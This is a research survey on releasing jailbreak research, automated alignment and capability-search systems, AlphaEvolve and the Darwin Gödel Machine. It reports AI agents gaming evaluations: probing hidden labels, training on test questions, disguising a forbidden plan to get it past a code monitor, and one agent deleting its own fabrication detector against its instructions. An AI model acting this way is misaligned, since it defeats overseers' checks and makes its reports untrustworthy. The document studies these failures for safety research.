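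*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, recounts how he, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors published the exercise in 2022. The Swiss government laboratory that ran the conference reviewed the article before they submitted it. Ekins and his co-authors left out details of the approach, though the journal's reviewers could see them, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The article led to invitations from governments and arms control bodies, but Ekins still asks whether publishing "should have even happened". The article mostly spread the idea, and withholding the details was a modest barrier because the company's software resembled open-source programs that anyone could download.

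The researchers recommended that owners of such models offer access through an API, which lets people send requests to a model running on the owner's servers, and give out code only on request. The owner can then watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have their own copies. They also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone who works on toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

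### What teams have released since 2024

*AutoRed* (2025) presents a method for generating adversarial prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) measures how chatbots' refusals weaken over long conversations, and *REPRO* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for the industry consortium MLCommons, using only known types of attack.

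| Work | Published | Held back | Who can get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Paper, judge's instructions, settings | Mutator's instructions | Nobody named |
| Dang and colleagues | Paper and code | No part named | – |
| *AutoRed* | Filtered prompts, for people who accept a responsible-use policy | Unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content | Nobody named |
| *ADVERSA* | Paper, general types of attack | Working prompts and two test goals | Researchers, on request |
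| *REPRO* | Code, strategies, starting prompts | Full set of attacks found | Affected companies, on request |
| Maple and colleagues | Scoring rules, overall grades, pooled results | Prompts, code, names of the attacks | Approved auditors and researchers |

Most of these teams published the method but withheld the working prompts, which fits the trade-offs in the first table. For *REPRO*, this offers only partial protection, because anyone with enough computing power can run the published code and build a similar archive. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) recommends sharing attack data only with verified safety researchers, and checking institutional affiliation before sharing a trained attacker. These checks are sensible, but they exclude independent researchers, and a verified researcher can still leak a file.

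Maple and colleagues reasoned most carefully about what to withhold. They treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm. For each type of harmful content they asked, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether attackers lack information or lack materials. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. They treated child sexual exploitation as equally sensitive, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to it, so they plan to publish those once they can attach margins of error.

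A team that withholds material hasn't necessarily done anything else to reduce the risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking, half of which released their code or prompts. Those that did were more likely to acknowledge dual use (70% against 44%) and to offer defensive advice or other countermeasures (41% against 26%). The survey found no other concrete countermeasure in the papers that withheld material.

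### Telling the developer first

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It has been rare in research on language technology. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found neither coordinated disclosure nor discussion of dual use in a sample of 80 security papers. The team behind *GPTFUZZER* (2023), an early program for generating jailbreaks, was among the exceptions. It informed the companies whose models it had attacked before publishing, and shared its attack templates only for research. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of a newer family of attacks, notes that some teams embargo their code while others release it immediately.

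The practice fits jailbreaks badly, partly because there is often no complete fix to wait for. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse the reported prompts, but a new search then finds others, as it did in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. One attack may also work on a dozen companies' models, some of them open-weight, and many attacks are variations on known tricks. *ADVERSA* was published without notice to any company because the successful approaches were already in the literature. *REPRO* offers its attacks to affected companies on request and states an intention to notify companies before submitting any future paper on a new type of attack.

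Benchmarks also raise the question of whether a company may stop the publication of a bad result. Under the MLCommons policy, the makers of the eight open-weight models could have done so only if their licences prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did. Maple and colleagues also sent preliminary results and their disclosure plan to outside experts, and helped draft advice for an international standard.

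### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies face the same choice when their models find weaknesses in other people's systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

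On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

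The two decisions are consistent if what matters is whether people still depend on the broken system. The remedy in December was to move to the newer standards, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would give attackers a head start on almost everyone.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because the finder can share the code for anyone to run. Independent cryptographers can't check the December findings in this way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The announcement also revealed to rivals that there was something to find.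 The companies argue that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. If so, secrecy only delays them, but the delay allows more time to switch to new standards.

The case is a precedent for release decisions, but it provides no evidence about quality-diversity methods because the companies have not said how their models searched.

### Evidence of real misuse

There is very little evidence that anyone has used a published attacker model or prompt archive to do harm. The ethics statements in *REPRO*, *ADVERSA* and *Jailbreak Foundry* mention possible misuse but cite no incidents. *GPTFUZZER* argued in 2023 that its templates added little risk because handwritten jailbreaks already worked well.

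Research does show that attackers could make use of known attacks. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models, and 20 of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. In the MLCommons test, known types of attack raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19%. These are laboratory results, mostly on models well behind the current best.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because misuse leaves few traces. Someone who runs an open model at home creates no log that a company can read. A provider that catches a jailbreak may not be able to tell whether the user found it in a paper or on a forum, or invented it. The case for withholding an archive therefore rests on caution, since a release can't be undone.

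### The case for openness

Replication is the clearest benefit of publishing. Attack success rates depend on many small choices, and the five attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt twice show how much a reader can lose by working only from the paper. Rainbow Teaming is an example. Dang and colleagues got much lower success rates from it than Meta had. They used a smaller mutator and lacked the original mutator's instructions, so nobody outside Meta's team can tell how much of the gap comes from the method.

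Shared benchmarks also depend on openness. Dang and colleagues could compare RainbowPlus with nine other methods partly because earlier teams had published their requests and results. JailbreakBench requires teams to publish their attack prompts when they submit results. But Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train on open prompts, which raises a model's score without making it more robust. For its ordinary safety benchmark, MLCommons divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test prompts, but outsiders must trust whoever holds them. The access MLCommons has so far given to its jailbreak attacks includes a review by one of its own member organisations, which is not very independent.

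Publishing attacks can also push developers to fix their models. Fang and colleagues named the models they tested, and reported that six of the published attacks never worked on GPT-5.1 but another worked 94% of the time. A company can't easily dismiss such a result when anyone can rerun the test. KataGo is the best example of a fix after a published attack. David Wu added the attack positions to its training, and within months the original attacks almost stopped working. Wu might have done the same after a private report, and nobody has compared public and private reporting for chatbots.

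These benefits come mainly from papers, code and named results. If auditors and the affected developers can see a fresh archive of working prompts, publishing it adds little, so the archive is the easiest thing to withhold from the public.

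## DiscoPOP: language models searching for new preference-training objectives

After finding attacks that work, a developer still has to train the chatbot to resist them. Meta's researchers fine-tuned theirs on refusals to the prompts Rainbow Teaming had found. However, the industry's standard method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A formula called the loss, or objective, determines how each pair changes the model. Experts designed these formulas by hand until Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write new ones. They named their favourite DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization.

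### Learning from pairs of answers

In the older method, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This works, but it is complicated and often unstable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible chatbot under the two-stage method satisfies

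π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty on drift, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β · log(π / π_ref) + β · log Z. Nobody can calculate Z for all possible answers, but a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. It cancels in the same way when a GFlowNet compares two attack prompts. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all the pairs:

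L = −log σ(β · ρ)

ρ = log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)]

The preferred answer is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, ρ, starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so −log σ is large when ρ is very negative and approaches zero as ρ grows.

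β decides how far the model may move. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.31 when ρ reaches 1. With β = 0.05, ρ has to reach 20. The penalty on drift is therefore still there, hidden in the comparison with the frozen copy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

Training also pushes on each pair in proportion to σ(−βρ), which is one half at the start, close to 1 for a pair the model ranks badly wrong, and close to 0 for a pair it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

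### A hundred losses written by GPT-4

Other hand-made losses keep the quantity βρ but apply a different function to it. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βρ), and IPO uses (βρ − 1)². Lu and colleagues searched for a better function by repeating these steps.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the problem and the code of several known losses, with the score each one achieved.
2. It proposes a new loss as a short piece of code.
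3. Automatic tests check that the code works. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
4. The program uses the new loss to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a public set of preference pairs, with all other settings unchanged.
5. The trained model takes MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, and GPT-4 marks its answers out of 10.
6. The loss and its score go into GPT-4's prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

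Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses in this way. The search has no grid and no reward for variety, so it isn't quality-diversity search, but GPT-4 still produced some variety. In a warm-up experiment on image classification, it proposed a known idea, tuned it, switched to a different one, and then combined the two. The combination performed better than either idea alone.

The DiscoPOP loss is

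f = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ), with w = σ(βρ / 0.05)

The first term is the DPO loss written another way, and the second is an exponential. The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as ρ goes from negative to positive, so the DPO loss applies to pairs the model ranks wrongly and the exponential applies to the others.

| βρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
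| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The DPO loss falls steadily, while DiscoPOP's has a dip just below zero and a hump just above it. At the start of training, the model can therefore lower its DiscoPOP loss by moving slightly towards the *rejected* answer. The usual hand-made losses are convex, which rules out this shape. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may help by adding randomness or by acting as a kind of curriculum, but they didn't test either idea.

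The dip can also trap a model. In one test, GPT-2, a small and old language model, was trained to write positive film reviews. With DiscoPOP at β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and at β of 2.5 or more, training collapsed. The search tested losses only at β = 0.05, so it could not reject a loss for failing at other settings.

### How much better the discovered loss was

The table compares DPO with DiscoPOP and with DBAQL, the loss that scored highest during the search.

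| Test | DPO | DiscoPOP | DBAQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, the search task (out of 10) | 7.89 | 7.92 | 7.98 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: answers that beat GPT-4's | 11.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 12.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts that beat human-preferred ones | 88.3% | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 82.8% | 81.9% | 78.7% |

On the search task, DiscoPOP beat DPO by 0.03 points. Two models trained with the same DPO loss, one by Lu and colleagues and one already public, differed by more, 0.08 points. DBAQL scored highest in the search but did worse than DPO on every other test in the table, which often happens when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores.

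DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven discovered losses listed in the paper. Lu and colleagues singled it out for its unusual shape and its good results on the held-out tasks. Because those tasks influenced the choice, they slightly overstate its performance. The gain on AlpacaEval is about two points, with a standard error of about one point on each score, and the public DPO model scored 14.7% after the length adjustment, practically the same as DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP showed no gain on summaries. On the film reviews, it produced more positive text with less drift when β was between 0.025 and 0.1.

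DiscoPOP is a competitive loss, but there is little evidence that it is better than existing ones. The more important result is that GPT-4, without expert guidance between trials, needed only about a hundred training runs to match losses that specialists had derived from theory.

### Better at following which preferences?

Lu and colleagues introduce preference training as a remedy for harmful and unethical output, but none of their tests measures harm. The tests measure whether a judge likes the answers, whether summaries are good and whether reviews are positive. The loss contains only probabilities, so what it teaches depends on the training pairs. When a user asks for help with a poisoning, a better loss trains the model more effectively to do whatever the preferred answers do, whether that is refusing or giving the recipe. It therefore makes the model more useful to whoever chose the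 pairs, but safer only if the pairs favor safe answers.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the losses, scored the models during the search, and also scored the AlpacaEval and summary tests. Selecting on one judge's scores favours whatever that judge overrates, as in the search that Meta's team guided with Llama Guard's scores. Judges are known to overrate long answers, for example, and AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length because the first version rewarded it. Only the film-review test used a different scorer, a sentiment classifier.

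DiscoPOP left little room for gaming the judge, since a formula with two terms can hardly encode the judge's quirks. Later systems leave far more room because they let agents choose the training data and rewrite the whole training program.

### Agents that look for alignment methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue for automating alignment research because there are many more promising directions than researchers. They say that any time researchers spend on well-defined problems is taken from vaguer ones that need human judgment. Anthropic adds that safety research must speed up to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

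Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the student scores 75%, then PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

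The 0.97 is probably inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring and so tune to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

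The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Fixing these exploits led to new ones, as it did for developers who patch training environments.

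In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the scoring harder to game. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, training for about 30 minutes per method. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. A method's score on each safety benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, and its total score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't ignore one benchmark and still score well. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics,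 general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Its gains mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit that probes a model through simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise.

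Of the methods that agents proposed against power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. So a preference loss does improve safety when the preference pairs favor safe behavior. The agents achieved this by building the right data and choosing among known objectives, without needing a new one like DiscoPOP.

The same study collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

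Their monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In the others, agents built training data in the style of the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a partly trained version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This setup, in which a current model helps align its successor, would matter most in practice, but the score covers only the ten failures that the data targeted.

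### Whether the agents need variety

Without assigned starting directions, Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own predictions. Giving each agent a different direction prevented this and produced better scores sooner. In contrast, Chen and colleagues' agents did just as well without human ideas to start from, and the diversity of their ideas did not correlate with their scores. However, these agents had begun with a shared literature survey, which may have had the same effect as human ideas.

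Chen and colleagues also tried something close to novelty search, accepting a method only if a judge model rated it new enough. The resulting method did much better on power-seeking in the Petri audit but worse on flattery. In Wen and colleagues' early trials, evolutionary search looked less promising than letting the agent read its training logs and decide, though they had not tested this at full scale. A method can fail because of one bad setting, and an algorithm that uses only the score may then discard the whole idea.

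### The same loop with a different score

These loops are not specific to safety. Lu and colleagues' warm-up task was image classification, and they describe their work as a small step towards self-improving language models, which could have unintended effects. Others have since used similar loops to search for capability improvements.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to redesign a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The system archives each attempt's code, results and a written diagnosis, and favours promising and unusual earlier attempts when it chooses what to modify. After 63 variants, the overall score of a small mathematics model had risen from 47.8 to 52.5. Its score on one competition rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or five more problems out of 30. The overall score also guided the search, so it is probably somewhat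 inflated.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents run 1,197 trials on three training programs without a person choosing any of the trials. The score of a small language model trained from scratch rose by 38.7%, partly because an agent found a faster way to run part of the network and later agents used the saved time to train on more data. The other two programs improved by 0.81% and 4.59%. The agents mostly combined known techniques.

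*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an untuned model, ten hours on one GPU and a benchmark to improve, which can be any target the person running the test chooses. The best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own tuned versions of the same models. Some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% with agents that first listed strategies from published papers and then changed one component at a time.

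Rank and colleagues wanted their benchmark to help people track the automation of AI research and its risks. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how well they had taught models to do such research, with recursive self-improvement as the stated aim. They built 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them and trained their own models on the good recordings. Their larger model's score rose from 13.1 to 30.0 points. Safety was the second-largest category of practice task, at 14.6%, so training to fix safety failures was part of training to improve models in general.

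Safety researchers are not to blame for the loop, because capability versions appeared before Chen and colleagues' study, and AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms, came earlier still. People who want to raise a mathematics score don't need to copy an alignment harness.

A more serious objection is that the loop helps capability more than alignment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that capability researchers can usually measure the ability they want to improve, while nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Alignment researchers therefore have to optimise stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Their half-hour experiments suit failures that show up quickly, but other failures may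 appear only after days of autonomous work, and progress on those could fall behind progress on capability.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a safety case that looks sound but isn't, which could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still 10%, and a reviewer who assumes independence will be far too confident.

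Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues claim to have solved this, since both chose problems with a measurable answer. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to shift from having ideas to designing good tests. Test design may be where people are still hardest to replace. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans are still pivotal, above all in coming up with the ideas. Its benchmark, HackBench, showed that current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks.

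## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: the same methods used to raise capability

The agents that searched for better alignment methods and training recipes worked from logs of earlier attempts. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for faster, shorter or more accurate computer programs. It keeps its earlier attempts in a database modelled partly on MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Rainbow Teaming adapted to find jailbreaks.

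### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for better programs, where a person defines what counts as better. The person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeatedly changes those blocks and scores the resulting programs.

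1. It draws a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material, such as a research paper.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of old code and its replacement. A fast Gemini model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits to make a child program.
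5. Evaluators run the child on easy tests, and on harder ones only if it does well. Evaluating one program can take about 100 hours of computing.
6. The child goes into the database with its scores.

The database borrows two ideas for preserving variety. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, where kinds can differ in, for example, program length or code complexity (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). In an island model, several populations evolve mostly apart, so an early success in one can't take over all of them. Novikov and colleagues say only that their algorithm is inspired by both, so outsiders don't know the exact rules.

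The team also found that scoring programs on more measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They explain that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so the language model sees more varied examples. This applies the usual argument for quality diversity to prompts.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of language-model outputs. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines with thousands of outputs. To test whether the evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing on its database of earlier programs. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. On one of those problems, using only a single small language model also gave worse results.

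### What it improved

| Task | Gain | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Rounding to whole and half numbers, so that the recipe is exact |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 instead of 592 | The arrangement itself is the proof |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Simulation on unseen workloads, then measurement across the fleet |
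| A matrix operation used in training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% | Timing on real chips, with half the cases held back |
| An attention operation on GPUs | 32% faster | Random inputs, then review by human experts |

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen's method cut this to 49. Large matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by applying the same method repeatedly, so the saving grows with matrix size, but slowly. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 2.807 with 49 multiplications and 2.792 with 48. AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods, through 15 successive mutations.

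The data-centre result is short enough to follow by hand. Google's scheduler gives each available machine a priority for a waiting job, and AlphaEvolve found this formula:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each, the priority is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine where it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the priority is about −10.1. The scheduler ranks the first machine higher because the job would leave the second with plenty of free memory but almost no processor capacity to use it. The formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but not assign a job to a machine that can't run it.

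In all these cases the evaluation function was hard to exploit. For example, the test for the training operation was its running time on real hardware, and AlphaEvolve could change only how the program divided the work, not the mathematics. This may be why the paper has no examples of cheating like those in earlier sections.

The gain for Gemini is modest because, as the two percentages imply, the operation took up only about a twentieth of training time. The bigger saving may have been in engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning such an operation used to take several months and now takes days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the old figure as weeks. The chip result is weaker still. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip, but design software used later in the process independently found the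 same waste.

### Later uses

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, a year on, Google's engineers were using the system regularly to design the next generation of AI chips. It found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing to disk in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Google's own gain was only 1%, probably because its code was already closer to optimal. Outside computing, the system helped reduce one type of DNA sequencing error by 30%.

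Any Google Cloud customer has been able to pay for AlphaEvolve since July 2026, at a price based on the size and length of the search, according to an article on a Chinese technology site (钟, 2026, *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务*). Free, open-source systems of the same type had appeared much sooner. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, lists three. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described how Google DeepMind used teams of agents to speed up quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

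AlphaEvolve still requires a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it, found that they spent many months adjusting problem statements and scores before the search produced valid solutions. AlphaEvolve has a quality-diversity archive, but it works toward a fixed goal set by a person and stops being useful once that goal is met.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

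In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for realistic AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes an agent's code, tries the new agent on programming tasks and keeps a record of every agent that still works.

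The agents are programs that give a language model tools and instructions, while the model stays frozen. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes up one general improvement, phrased like a feature request to a software project.
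3. The parent agent implements the request in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code properly. The strongest agents attempt 200.
5. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Unlike MAP-Elites, this archive has no grid and never replaces anything. It gets its variety from the rule for choosing parents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

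w = [1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))] · [1 / (1 + n)]

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table works through an invented archive of three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 23% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 55% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 22% |

Agent A is the best, but the search has already tried nine variations on it, so the less explored agent B is more than twice as likely to be selected next. Even agent C has about the same chance as A. The agents can rewrite their tools and instructions, but not this selection rule.

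Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in six languages. The agents' score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best human-designed open-source agent whose results others had reproduced. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is fairer, because choosing the best of 80 agents by their scores on 50 tasks selects partly for luck.

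The improvements were the kind a competent engineer would make. Later agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and choose the best of several attempts at a task. One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### What the archive and self-modification each contributed

The researchers repeated the runs with parts of the system removed.

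| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress. That version is a weak baseline, though, because it has to build on its latest change even when the change was a mistake. A better test of what the stepping stones add is a version that always builds on the best agent so far, which the full system beat by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, scores fell twice before rising again.

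Self-modification added 10 or 11 points. When the original agent made all the changes, the gain was still roughly 60% of the total, so most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at improving agents. The evidence for these differences is weak on SWE-bench because no repeat runs are reported. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with the gaps in the table.

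### The agent that removed its own detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a safety problem. When its context grew very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers ran 150 rounds to find agents that did this less.

To catch the false reports, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score between 0 and 2.

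One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. With no markers to copy, the detector found nothing, and the agent kept inventing tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing claims about tools it had not used, so selection by score would have favored the agent that cheated.

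The researchers had hidden the detection functions from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. They discovered this case because the archive recorded every change to the code, so a person could read what the winning agent had altered. Reading every change is practical for a few short edits to one program, but would be much harder in a system that made thousands.

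### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting itself. This makes sense if the task is programming, but an agent that learns to write better poems won't necessarily write better code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption by putting the agent and the procedure that modifies it into one program, so that both can change. Most of the team worked at Meta or did the research there as interns.

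They tested it on tasks other than coding. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. These agents practised on walking and then faced a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
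|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
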